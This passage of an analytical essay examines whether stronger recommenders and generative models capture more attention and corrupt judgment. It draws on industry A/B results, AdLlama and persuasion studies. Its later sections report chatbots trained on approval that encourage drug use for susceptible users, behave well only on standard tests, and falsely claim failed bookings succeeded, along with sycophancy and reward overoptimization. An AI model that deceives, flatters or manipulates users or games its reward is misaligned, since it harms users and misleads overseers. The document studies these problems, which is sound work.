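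Kuaishou, the Chinese video company, also found that its live-stream recommender kept improving as it grew larger, but by less and less (*OneLive*; Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The company deployed a version with only 80 million parameters because of the limits on running it in production.

### Large gains in accuracy, small gains in time

Researchers usually measure accuracy offline, by checking a model's predictions against records of what people did. They then run an A/B test to see whether the more accurate model changes behavior. The offline and A/B results can differ greatly.

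*GEMs* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2026) describes a Kuaishou recommender that can use up to 100,000 of a person's past interactions. In offline tests, the video a person went on to choose was among the model's top 100 suggestions 15.5% of the time, compared with 12.8% for the best rival, an improvement of 21%.

Kuaishou then gave the new model to 5% of its users for a week and compared them with another 5%, whose recommender used only their last 256 interactions. Total time in the app rose by 0.13% on Kuaishou and 0.17% on Kuaishou Lite, a separate version of the app. For someone who spends two hours a day there, 0.17% is about 12 seconds a day.

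| System | Gain in offline accuracy | Gain in time |
|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, longer histories | 21% | 0.13% and 0.17% of app time |
| Kuaishou, live streams | 13% to 17% | 0.58% and 0.41% of watch time |
| Netflix, 1-billion-parameter model | 7% to 23% | Positive tests, but no sizes published |

The comparisons aren't exact. Kuaishou's offline tests used different baselines from its A/B tests, and Netflix's larger model also had a new training objective and better handling of new titles. The live-stream figures cover only live streams, so some of the added time may have come from other videos in the same app. Even so, a recommender can evidently become much better at predicting what people will choose without keeping them watching much longer.

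One reason is that people would have found many of those videos or shows anyway. Zielnicki and colleagues compared people to whom Netflix recommends a title with average users who don't get the recommendation. The first group is much more likely to play it, but 51% of the difference is because they already liked that sort of thing. Another 42% is because the recommendation influences them more than it would an average user. Only 7% is the effect the recommendation would have on anyone. A model can raise its offline score just by getting better at predicting choices that a recommendation doesn't affect.

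Another reason is that a better video often replaces a slightly worse one. Someone with half an hour to spare may enjoy the half hour more and still stop when it ends.

A more capable recommender can also increase clicks more than watch time. In the live-stream test, the new recommender raised clicks by 1.73% on Kuaishou and 2.70% on Kuaishou Lite, several times the increase in watch time. The average time watched per click therefore fell by about 1% and 2%, respectively.

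Chen and colleagues are more optimistic, writing that a 0.1% reduction in loss typically raises a platform's most important metrics by more than 0.5%. This is compatible with Kuaishou's results, because loss is different from the accuracy measures in the table and the metrics may not include time spent. But the rule comes from earlier work, and their own experiments test predictions rather than the behavior of live users.

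### What Meta credits to ranking

Meta reports much larger gains, though its figures mix several kinds of growth. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg said the company's recommendation systems had led to 5% more time on Facebook and 10% more on Threads, Meta's rival to X. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, specified that changes made in that quarter alone had produced the Threads gain. Threads was about two years old, so its recommender presumably had more obvious faults left to fix.

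On the same call, Meta also reported that video time on Instagram had risen by more than 30% since the previous year, and that total time on Facebook and Instagram in the United States had grown by at least 10%. Those figures include the effects of new users, new features and changes in what creators post, as well as better ranking.

In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li reported that time on Instagram had again grown by at least 10% in a year, "largely driven" by better recommendations, and that video time on Facebook had risen by 9%. She said that Meta's largest single-release improvement to Reels ranking, which combined a new architecture with a longer record of each user's behavior, increased the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%.

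| Quarter | Gains credited to ranking | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | Time on Facebook 5%, time on Threads 10% | Instagram video time over 30% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Instagram sessions 0.15%, from one release | Instagram time at least 10%, Facebook video time 9% |

It would take more than 60 releases like that one to increase sessions by 10%. The comparison is a little unfair to Meta, because Li said the release had a particularly strong effect on time spent but gave no number. But if the best release added so little to sessions, double-digit growth must come from many changes or from something besides ranking.

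The gains Meta credits to ranking may also total more than the actual growth in time spent. If Facebook's 5% came from one quarter's work, four such quarters would raise time spent by 22% in a year. Facebook's video time grew by less than half that in the year to mid-2026. Later gains may have been smaller, or ranking may have offset losses elsewhere. Meta didn't describe the experiments behind the 5%. If it added up the results of winning tests, the total would be too high, for the same reason that Upworthy's winning headlines looked better than they were.

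Revenue is a poor substitute for these figures. Meta (2026) reported that revenue rose by 26% in the third quarter of 2026, but time spent on its apps didn't necessarily rise as much. In the previous quarter, when revenue rose by 28%, Meta showed 14% more ads and charged 12% more for each. The number of ads rose partly because Meta had more users and showed more ads per session.

Better models may instead be extracting more money from each minute people spend. In the second quarter of 2026, new advertising models raised clicks on Facebook's ads by 8.3% and conversions, such as purchases, by 15.7%. These gains are far larger than any published gain in time spent from a single change to a feed. A person has a fixed number of hours to give an app, but can easily click on a different ad. The figures don't show whether the models got better at finding products people were glad to buy or at choosing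 moments to tempt them.

### Are people spending more time on social media?

Surveys by GWI, a market research firm, found that time on social media fell by almost 10% from 2022 to the end of 2024, although North America was an exception. During this period, social media companies were improving their models and spreading short-form video. If stronger recommenders were taking control of more of people's time, total use should have risen.

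Surveys rely on people's estimates of their own use, which are often inaccurate. A constant error would have little effect on the trend, but people may have understated their use more as criticism of social media grew. The figures also end before the growth Meta reported for 2025 and 2026, so they can't show whether the decline has continued.

Meta can grow while the total falls, because platforms take time from each other. Suppose someone spends an hour a day on each of two apps. The first improves its feed and gains three minutes, all taken from the second. The second then improves its own feed and takes the three minutes back. Each company's A/B test shows a gain of about 5%, but the person still spends two hours a day in total.

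Some experimental evidence supports this kind of substitution. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, people spent less time on Facebook and more on other sites, mainly other social media. An A/B test inside one app measures how much time the app gains, but not where that time came from. If the gains in the industry's tests are mostly minutes taken from other apps, they could continue for years without increasing the total time people spend on apps.

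Engagement may also be saturating. People have to sleep and work, and the easiest hours to capture may already be taken. Someone who watches short videos for a whole bus ride can't watch more of them there, however good they are. Further growth would then have to come from activities people are less willing to give up, so the same improvement in a recommender would add fewer minutes than it once did.

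Under either explanation, recommenders could still be getting more potent, because a company might need a much stronger system just to keep an hour that rivals are also trying to win. But the decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that more capable optimizers can keep taking more of people's time regardless of what else people want to do. Such optimizers should be able to take time from sleep and television as well as from each other.

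Total time did not decline in North America as it did elsewhere. North Americans use largely the same apps as Europeans, so differences in recommenders seem unlikely to explain the exception. Local habits, regulation and the available alternatives may matter more.

### More engagement or stronger exploits?

In the model of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, better content and stronger impulse both make sessions longer. Longer sessions alone therefore don't show that stronger optimization finds more potent exploits. Showing that also requires evidence that, as recommenders improve, people's use of them increases more than their approval.

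Netflix's holdback experiment offers a little evidence on this. With the improved recommender, people watched 1.3% more titles for at least 45 minutes, or to the end if the title was shorter, and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. But the share of plays that earned a thumbs-up fell slightly, as did the share that lasted at least 30 minutes. The ratio of positive to negative ratings didn't change. Aridor and colleagues suggest that people who play more titles get further down the list of what they like, so the extra titles tend to be worse matches. They judge the average match quality to be about the same overall.

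This looks more like a small amount of extra, slightly less satisfying viewing than like a stronger exploit. But the evidence is limited, because watching for 45 minutes is itself engagement. Netflix also trains its recommender on thumbs ratings, so the ratings aren't an independent check on the recommender.

The titles people watch are more informative. If Netflix went back to matrix factorization, a standard index of how concentrated viewing is on the biggest titles would rise by 37.5%, according to Zielnicki and colleagues. The 60 days of improvements lowered a similar index by another 1.2%, mostly by moving plays from the top 5% of titles to moderately popular ones. If the search had found a formula almost nobody could resist, viewing would more likely have become concentrated on the shows that used it.

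Wider spread of viewing across titles supports better matching, but not conclusively. A recommender that learned each person's own weakness would also spread viewing, because one person might be unable to stop watching murder mysteries and another dating shows.

Meta's Li called the increase in reshares and time spent a strong indicator of "better content-to-user matching". That is probably true in some cases, such as when the company's survey-based model for Facebook Reels raised both engagement and the number of high ratings. But Meta can't tell from time spent alone whether a gain came from better matching or from exploiting users' attention.

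The experiments that did find a gap between use and approval mostly turned a feature such as autoplay on or off, or compared a ranked feed with a chronological one. They show that a platform can get people to spend more time on it than they want, but they don't compare a weaker recommender with a stronger one.

A holdback experiment could test whether people want to spend the extra time that newer recommenders get from them. A company could keep some users on a recommender that is several years old and offer both groups the kind of daily limits that Allcott and colleagues tested. If users of the newer recommender set stricter limits for themselves and were willing to pay more to keep them, at least part of the extra engagement would be time they would rather have back.

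## What changes when systems generate content instead of selecting it?

A recommender can do no better than the best item in its catalog. A generator, such as a language model that writes ads or a model that makes videos from descriptions, can produce new items and use people's responses to improve the next ones. This is more like adjusting pixels to find an adversarial image than like an editor picking a headline from a list.

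Despite their name, generative recommenders, such as Netflix's, select existing content instead of generating it. Meta introduced one for ads in the second quarter of 2026. It uses language models to predict which existing ad is best for each person, instead of scoring every possible ad separately.

Feeds have mostly relied on creators for this part of the search. Machines could make it faster and cheaper. They could also learn from far more evidence, because a model can train on millions of other people's videos, while a creator learns mostly from their own and a few rivals' hits.

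### How much does a bigger catalog help?

Suppose the appeal of videos to one viewer follows a bell curve, and a perfect recommender always finds the best one. The appeal of that video depends on the size of the catalog:

| Videos in the catalog | Expected appeal of the best one (standard deviations above average) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.1 |

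Expanding a catalog from a thousand videos to a million adds 1.6 standard deviations, expanding it from a million to a billion adds only 1.2, and doubling it again adds about 0.1.

In July 2026, Zuckerberg said Meta's new image and video models would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to what friends and creators post. If generated videos are about as good and as varied as existing ones, a nearly infinite supply would help much less than that phrase suggests.

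A generator would add more if its typical output were better. If its average video were one standard deviation more appealing than the average existing video, the best of 1,000 would score 4.2, about the same as the best of 50,000 existing videos. A generator would also help viewers with unusual interests. If only ten existing videos cover exactly what someone likes, the best scores 1.5, and generating another 1,000 would raise the best score to 3.2.

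A large catalog may be more valuable than the bell curve implies, because extreme hits would be more common if appeal had a heavy tail. Views are spread very unevenly, but they make the tail of appeal look heavier than it is, because recommenders can turn small differences in appeal into huge differences in views.

### An ad writer trained on clicks

The best-measured example of a generator trained on engagement is AdLlama, a language model that rewrites ads on Facebook. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta built and tested it. An advertiser writes some text, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run. Meta's delivery system then favors the versions that perform best.

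Meta's earlier models had learned to imitate examples of ads rewritten to instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question". AdLlama also learned from clicks, in two steps:

1. Meta trained a reward model, which scores a text by how many clicks it is likely to get, on about 7 million pairs of ads written by people. The ads in each pair differed only in their main text, so the picture and the target audience couldn't explain why one got more clicks.
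2. AdLlama wrote new ads, the reward model scored them, and training made AdLlama more likely to write the kinds of text that scored well.

The second step maximized:

predicted click score − β × drift from the starting model − α × length

The constant β sets the size of a penalty that discourages AdLlama from writing very differently from the model it started as. Meta added a second penalty, whose size is set by α, because the ads were getting too long.

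From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained by imitation. AdLlama raised click rates by an estimated 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or one extra click for every 500 impressions. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%.

This is one of the few experiments that strengthen the optimizer while keeping the target fixed, as the premise about stronger optimization requires. The stronger optimizer did better on clicks, but the researchers didn't ask whether people were glad they had clicked, so we can't tell whether the ads were more useful or just more effective bait. Clicks are a proxy even for what advertisers want, which is usually sales. Jiang and colleagues used them because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal.

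The experiment also compared one AI model with another, so it doesn't show that AdLlama writes better ads than people do. Some of the gain may also have come from selection. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their ads, though no more ads overall, so Meta's delivery system had more versions to choose from. If the versions' performance follows a bell curve, the best of five is expected to be 1.16 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.03 for the best of four.

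### What limits a generator?

Feedback on any one item is noisy. Jiang and colleagues used ads with at least 2,000 impressions. At a click rate of 3.1%, 2,000 impressions produce 62 clicks, and chance alone typically moves such a count by about 13%. Reliably detecting the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% in a single pair would take around 120,000 impressions of each version. Millions of pairs average out the noise, but only for patterns that recur across many ads, so the model learns very little from a brilliant line that appears once.

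The reward model was also a weak predictor of clicks. Between two ads it hadn't trained on, it gave the higher score to the one with more clicks about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If scores and click rates both follow bell curves, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. Using such a score to choose the best of 1,000 texts would yield one only 0.7 standard deviations above the average click rate, compared with 3.2 for a perfect predictor. These figures slightly understate the model's accuracy, because luck decided some of the comparisons and even a perfect predictor would have got those wrong.

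When Meta trained AdLlama for longer, its score from the reward model kept rising, but its ads became irrelevant or repetitive. This is another example of Goodhart's law, which is a greater danger for generators than for selectors. A generator can produce text unlike anything the reward model learned from, and a high score for such text may not indicate a good ad. A selector using a poor score can also choose a bad ad, but a person wrote that ad to make sense.

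Meta used human ratings and a second reward model, trained on different data, to choose a version from before the decline. Together with the penalty for drift, this choice kept AdLlama close to familiar kinds of writing. That probably improved its ads, but it also kept the search away from unfamiliar text, where any new exploit would have to be.

AdLlama learned only from old ads, not from responses to the ads it generated. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a later version could learn from its own results and might discover new trends by trying formats absent from the historical data. AdLlama was also small, with 7 billion parameters, and built on a model from 2023. Its results therefore provide little evidence about what a much stronger model could do with continuous feedback.

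Another limit is that a thousand versions from one model may share the same tone, structure and selling points. If three-quarters of the variation in appeal comes from things that all the versions share, the best will be only 1.6 standard deviations above their average, which is no better than choosing from 12 independent items. Jiang and colleagues warn of a possible trade-off between performance and creativity, and say that a platform needs variety in its ads to give users a good experience.

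### From ad text to pictures and video

The headline and thumbnail systems described earlier mostly choose from material that people supply. Advertising has moved further toward generation. By mid-2026, over 9 million small businesses were using at least one of Meta's AI ad tools, and use of the company's image generator had more than doubled in a quarter. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* describes a newer image model that can draw on Instagram for social context.

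Meta has also introduced a tool that helps advertisers use an ad's results to decide what to make next. This is close to a closed loop, in which responses to generated content shape the next round of content. Meta has reported adoption of these tools, but not how much better the ads perform than human-made ones.

We can't answer that question from Meta's revenue figures either. Ads using its end-to-end automated tools were bringing in $60 billion a year in October 2025 and more than $75 billion by July 2026, but these tools also choose audiences, placements and budgets. Meta's example of a success was an Indian clothing brand that got 13% more purchases after automating those three choices, which don't include creating the ads.

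### Feeds of generated video

In September 2025, OpenAI released Sora, an app where people could make short videos with AI, share them and remix videos made by others. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026), the company wanted the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that short videos bring to TikTok, YouTube and Meta.

Sora had 100,000 downloads on its first day despite being invitation-only, and reportedly reached a million faster than ChatGPT had, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs*. It also topped the US App Store charts. But IBTimes UK reports that downloads peaked at over 3 million in November and had fallen to about 1.1 million by February. December downloads were 32% lower than November's, although most apps do well in December, and users' spending was also falling (Engadget's *OpenAI is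 shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026)).

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would shut down Sora. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives the closing dates as April 26 for the app and website and September 24 for the service that let developers use the model.

Cost was a large part of the reason OpenAI discontinued Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the app was using significant computing power when AI companies were short of it. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) includes it among the company's unprofitable products. On TikTok, creators bear the cost of making videos and a hit can reach millions of viewers, whereas a video generated for one person has to recover its cost in very few viewings.

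Sora's closure is therefore weaker evidence about attention than it appears. Downloads also count new users and don't measure how long existing ones stayed. Still, if Sora had held people's attention as well as TikTok does, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to find the computing power or start selling ads.

Meta's Vibes is harder to judge. It began in September 2025 as a feed of AI-generated videos inside the Meta AI app, and in October Zuckerberg said retention was "looking good so far". eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026) reports that Meta began testing a separate app in February 2026. Meta said Vibes had performed well but wouldn't give user numbers, according to TechCrunch's *Meta tests a standalone app for its AI-generated 'Vibes' videos*.

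Meta said that people generated three times as much content in its AI app in the last quarter of 2025 as a year earlier. Social Media Today's *Do you want to scroll through an endless feed* points out that this is misleading, because people had no simple way to make AI videos in the app before Vibes. The figure also doesn't show how much anyone watched. Zuckerberg didn't mention Vibes in his prepared remarks to investors in July 2026, which doesn't suggest that it was a big success.

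In Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, Ben Thompson writes that he found Vibes "genuinely compelling" but soon tired of his Sora feed. He cites an old rule of thumb that 90% of users only consume, 9% edit or share, and 1% create, and he thinks Meta built Vibes for the 90% while OpenAI built Sora for the 9%. This is one person's reaction, but Sora's falling downloads suggest that others lost interest too.

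Meta has since extended the idea from videos to software. Its Pocket app lets people describe a small game for an AI to build, and has a feed for exploring other people's games (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences*). Pocket was live across the United States by August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's Pocket app is now live across the US*). Games give a generator more to vary than videos do, because they respond to touch and can use the player's camera.

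In Sora, Vibes and Pocket, people still decide what to ask for. A feed can learn which results viewers watch without the generator being trained on viewing time. By contrast, Meta trained the generator itself on clicks in AdLlama.

### Has a closed loop beaten human creators?

An experiment could test whether generated videos themselves put viewers off or whether the AI label does. It would randomly show people either a generated video or a human-made one on the same subject, and tell half the viewers in each group that an AI made the video, whether or not it did. If people left generated videos early only when they saw the label, the label would be putting them off. If they also left early without the label, the generated videos would be worse at holding attention. Comparing the popularity of generated and human-made posts wouldn't settle the question, because their subjects and audiences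 differ.

Labels can also provide some evidence of what viewers want on reflection. If someone happily watches a clip but stops when they learn from the label that it is fake, they may not have wanted to watch it on reflection. But they may also just dislike AI, or stop because the label distracted them.

It is also hard to tell how much generated material people see. People had made over 20 billion images with Meta's products by October 2025, but most of those images may never have appeared in anyone's feed. Some generated videos do reach large audiences. *Meta Is Allowing Horrifying AI-Generated Videos of Adults Beating Children* (Christian, 2026) reports that such videos were going viral on Facebook. They show how generation can widen the search space, since nobody could legally film real versions. But viral examples don't show how much of what people watch is generated, or whether these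 videos hold attention better than other shocking ones.

None of these systems has been shown to hold attention better than human creators do. AdLlama comes closest to a closed loop, but it went through only one round of training, people chose which of its ads to run, and it was tested against another AI. Sora lost momentum within months despite the novelty of the medium, which counts against the idea that plentiful generated content is enough to capture people's time.

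It is much weaker evidence about a generator that learns continuously from what people watch. The small gains from better recommenders don't rule out larger gains from such a generator, because selection has diminishing returns even when it works perfectly. If such a generator outperforms people at making content, it will probably do so first in advertising, where text and pictures are cheap to make, clicks arrive quickly and advertisers will pay for a small improvement.

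## Would stronger optimizers find stronger exploits of judgment?

Meta trained AdLlama on clicks, which show that an ad got a response but not that anyone believed it. A company could also train a language model on signs of agreement or approval, such as thumbs-up ratings or answers to opinion surveys. The last step of the argument is that such training would corrupt people's judgment, and that stronger optimizers would corrupt it more.

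The case that stronger optimizers would find stronger exploits starts with the limits of recommenders. Most neither plan ahead nor create content, yet tuning them raised engagement in some ways that people reject. A language model can write a new message for one listener, ask questions and plan several turns ahead. If a weak search over a narrow set of options found exploitable patterns in people, a strong search over a vast set should find more, including some in how people form beliefs.

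Vendrov and Nixon open their essay with a similar thought from the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, that technology exceeds human vulnerabilities long before it surpasses human capability. Their own, more modest view is that recommenders are a good place to practice aligning AI with human values, and they guess that success there would solve 1% to 10% of the larger problem. They also give a roughly 30% chance that their picture of the world is wrong in a way that dramatically undermines the analysis.

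They added their 2021 note about weak evidence of harm in response to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. A further objection is that people worry about advanced AI because it might deliberately make plans in unfamiliar situations, which recommenders don't do. If that's right, feeds are weak evidence about advanced AI, whether their effects are small or large. The argument's starting point is also weaker than it sounds, because people rather than optimization came up with most of the techniques that hold attention online. Experiments that directly target choices and beliefs are better evidence.

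### Training software to steer choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) ran the closest human equivalent of a search for adversarial images. They trained a neural network on records of people playing a simple game to predict each player's next choice. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the first one's choices, and tested the adversary on new human players.

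In one game, people chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square but could choose when. It rewarded the target square early. Once a player had settled on that square, the adversary assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the player was unlikely to choose that one. The 157 players chose the target 70% of the time.

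In another game, players had to press a key for common shapes but not for rare ones. By changing only the order of 350 shapes, the adversary raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7. In a third, players invested money with a partner that chose how much to return. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings repaid generously at first and then kept more and more. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to equalize earnings, and it narrowed the gap, so the method can also be used to make outcomes fairer.

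An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm, rather than the model of human players, reached only 58.1% against that model. This supports the idea that better models of people give more control over them.

But a trained network may not have been necessary. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe an algorithm they designed by hand for a contest that used the same two-choice game. They reasoned that people like patterns, so the algorithm rewarded every second choice of the target, later every third, and so on, and broke off the pattern when a player strayed. It won the contest, and its 262 players chose the target 69.8% of the time.

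The players came from different samples, so the comparison with 70% is rough, but the trained adversary shows no clear advantage over human intuition. However, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) reports that methods built on quantitative models, rather than intuition, shaped choices best in its task.

*Learning to Lie* (2025) compares two attackers more directly. Twenty-five teams worked with an AI assistant that behaved normally for 10 rounds and then tried to lower the team's score for the next 15. One version planned its attacks with a cognitive model inspired by earlier research, while the other used a model learned from data. Teams did significantly worse against the learned model, and the damage from the cognitive model could have been due to chance. With only 12 or 13 teams per version, the evidence is suggestive at best.

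### Chatbots trained on approval

Pressing keys for pennies involves little judgment. Approval involves more, because a person who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up is saying it was good.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The chatbot had been through safety training and almost always behaved well at the start. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use and theft when users wanted to hear that these were fine. It also claimed to have booked tickets when the booking system had returned an error, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

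Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in simulated therapy conversations "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to those users and to behave properly with the other 98%. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

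Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of booking.

The experiment shows that training can find a weakness if the feedback contains one. It doesn't show how common such weaknesses are, because the researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harm. It also doesn't yet support the claim that planning makes things worse. Training over as many as ten steps, instead of one or two, was too unstable to produce much more harmful behavior.

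A real case followed within months, when OpenAI released an update on April 25, 2025 that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

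Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version of ChatGPT. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the A/B results and launched it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports, citing a *New York Times* investigation, that this version had won its tests because users came back more often. After a public backlash, OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

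This looks like an exploit of judgment, since people approved of the answers at first and many objected once they saw the pattern. But flattery is a very old trick, and OpenAI hasn't shown that the same people changed their minds. It also altered several things at once, so the case can't isolate the effect of training on ratings.

A weakness shared by only a small minority of users could still matter in a widely used system. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, and 2% of that is 10 million people.

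### How persuasion changes with size and training

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether stronger systems change more minds. 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. Before and after, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on the issue. On average across versions of the AI, participants moved 9.4 points further toward the AI's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

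| Change to the AI | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in the initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different later training | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted persuasiveness, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted persuasiveness, commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

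Larger models were more persuasive, but only by 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, adding 10 points would take about two million times as much. Among models that companies had trained with their own methods, size had no reliable effect. Targeted training increased persuasiveness more than size did, and it made a small open model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

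The personalization result is surprising because recommenders are best at matching content to individuals. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a 900-person study in which GPT-4, given personal information, had 81.2% higher odds of persuading people than humans without that information. But that comparison changes both the persuader and the information, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues varied only the information and found that its effect never exceeded one point.

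The AI persuaded people through the number of factual claims it made, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims also became less accurate as the AI made more of them. Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most effective methods would move people 15.9 points. In those conditions, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

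But the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't persuade more people. The falsehoods look more like a byproduct of making so many claims.

Being moved by evidence is usually sensible, but nobody can check 22 claims in nine minutes. Such persuasion counts as an exploit if people would change their minds back after learning which claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues report no test of this, but they found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

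Newer models seem to be better persuaders. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that recent models were more persuasive than real campaign ads, while earlier research had found older models about as persuasive as ads. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that a frontier AI beat expert human persuaders who had prepared and had incentives to win. The effects of both faded substantially within months, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable at follow-up. Neither comparison shows how much of the AI's advantage came from optimization for persuasion.

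### Rewarding a change of belief

Feeds rarely observe changes in belief, but researchers can get around this by training against simulated listeners. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model plays a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house, or a nutritionist advising a patient. The listener reports how convinced it is, from 0 to 1, and after three rounds the model receives:

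reward = final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score

The format score checks only the layout of the model's reasoning and claims. Moving a buyer from 0.1 to 0.6 therefore earns the model 0.5 plus a small bonus, whether or not the house is as described. Training on this reward significantly increased false information, misrepresentation and attempts to coerce belief.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) rewards the change in belief after every turn, which produced better persuaders than rewarding only the outcome.

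Together, these experiments show that a company could start optimizing for real people's beliefs without measuring them. But tricks that work on a simulated listener may not work on people. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary against a model built from human data, and it still did better against that model (76.4%) than against people (70%).

### When the score rises and the goal falls

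*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao and co-authors, measured how far optimization can go before it backfires. The researchers used a large model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to predict its ratings. They then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly. The predicted score kept rising, but the large model's rating rose and then fell. When they picked the best of many answers, the rating approximately followed:

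true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the system's usual ones, α sets the early gains, and β sets how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and falls back to zero when d is 10.

Newer experiments show parts of this pattern. In Williams and colleagues' tests, simulated satisfaction rose as the chatbot's behavior got worse, but the researchers didn't find an early stage in which more training helped users. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the best of 12 or 20 candidate replies, which is mild optimization, so their results don't show what happens under much stronger optimization.

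No published feed data show the whole curve. Tracing it would require measuring users' considered approval at several levels of optimization, but most experiments compare only two versions of a feed. The closest evidence is Facebook's finding that users rated its widest-reaching posts as worse for the world, but this compares posts within one feed and doesn't show approval falling as the company optimized the feed harder. Netflix's recent improvements left the quality of matches about the same, which could mean that Netflix is near the peak or just that the changes were small.

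### Can people protect their judgment?

Feeds mostly influence low-stakes choices, and so do the experiments with squares and smiley faces. People may be harder to influence when they have more to lose. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* warns that its results may not carry over to decisions such as whom to vote for or whether to make a large donation.

But people already bring serious decisions to chatbots. OpenAI said it hadn't fully recognized how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The *New York Times* identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with it, three of whom died. We can't tell from those cases how often the chatbot caused the crisis, but far more was at stake than wasted time.

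People can also think something over, ask a friend or look up the opposing argument. A nine-minute conversation leaves little time for this, so the experiments probably overstate the lasting influence the same message would have in ordinary life. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with an AI outside a study.

Consulting others helps much less if they rely on the same source, as when someone checks a chatbot's claim with a friend who asked the same chatbot. Automated judges aren't a complete answer either, because those in Williams and colleagues' experiments often missed the subtler manipulation.

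People learn to recognize tricks. Upworthy's headlines seem to have lost some of their appeal as readers got used to them, and the sycophantic GPT-4o lasted only days. But both were easy to spot. The chatbot that talked users out of booking tickets would be harder to catch, and a system that keeps learning from feedback can switch to new methods as people learn to resist the old ones.

There may also be a limit to how far people can be persuaded, as some theories of communication predict. The two-choice game fits that idea, since a trained network and a simple handmade rule both got people to choose the target about 70% of the time. But Shani-Narkiss and colleagues consider their result a lower bound, because they made several design decisions arbitrarily. Even if one conversation can only persuade people so far, a year of conversations could persuade them further. And if the limit is high,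 further gains matter less, because systems may already be able to persuade people substantially. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination would already move people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points.

The remaining objection, that people who approve of an agreeable chatbot may simply like it, is partly right. The Decoder reports that OpenAI later brought back a warmer tone because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness, and it would be patronizing to call every preference for a kind answer a weakness. But a preference for warmth can't explain all of the behavior that training on approval produced. A traveler who prefers a cheerful assistant still wouldn't want it to confirm a flight it failed to book.
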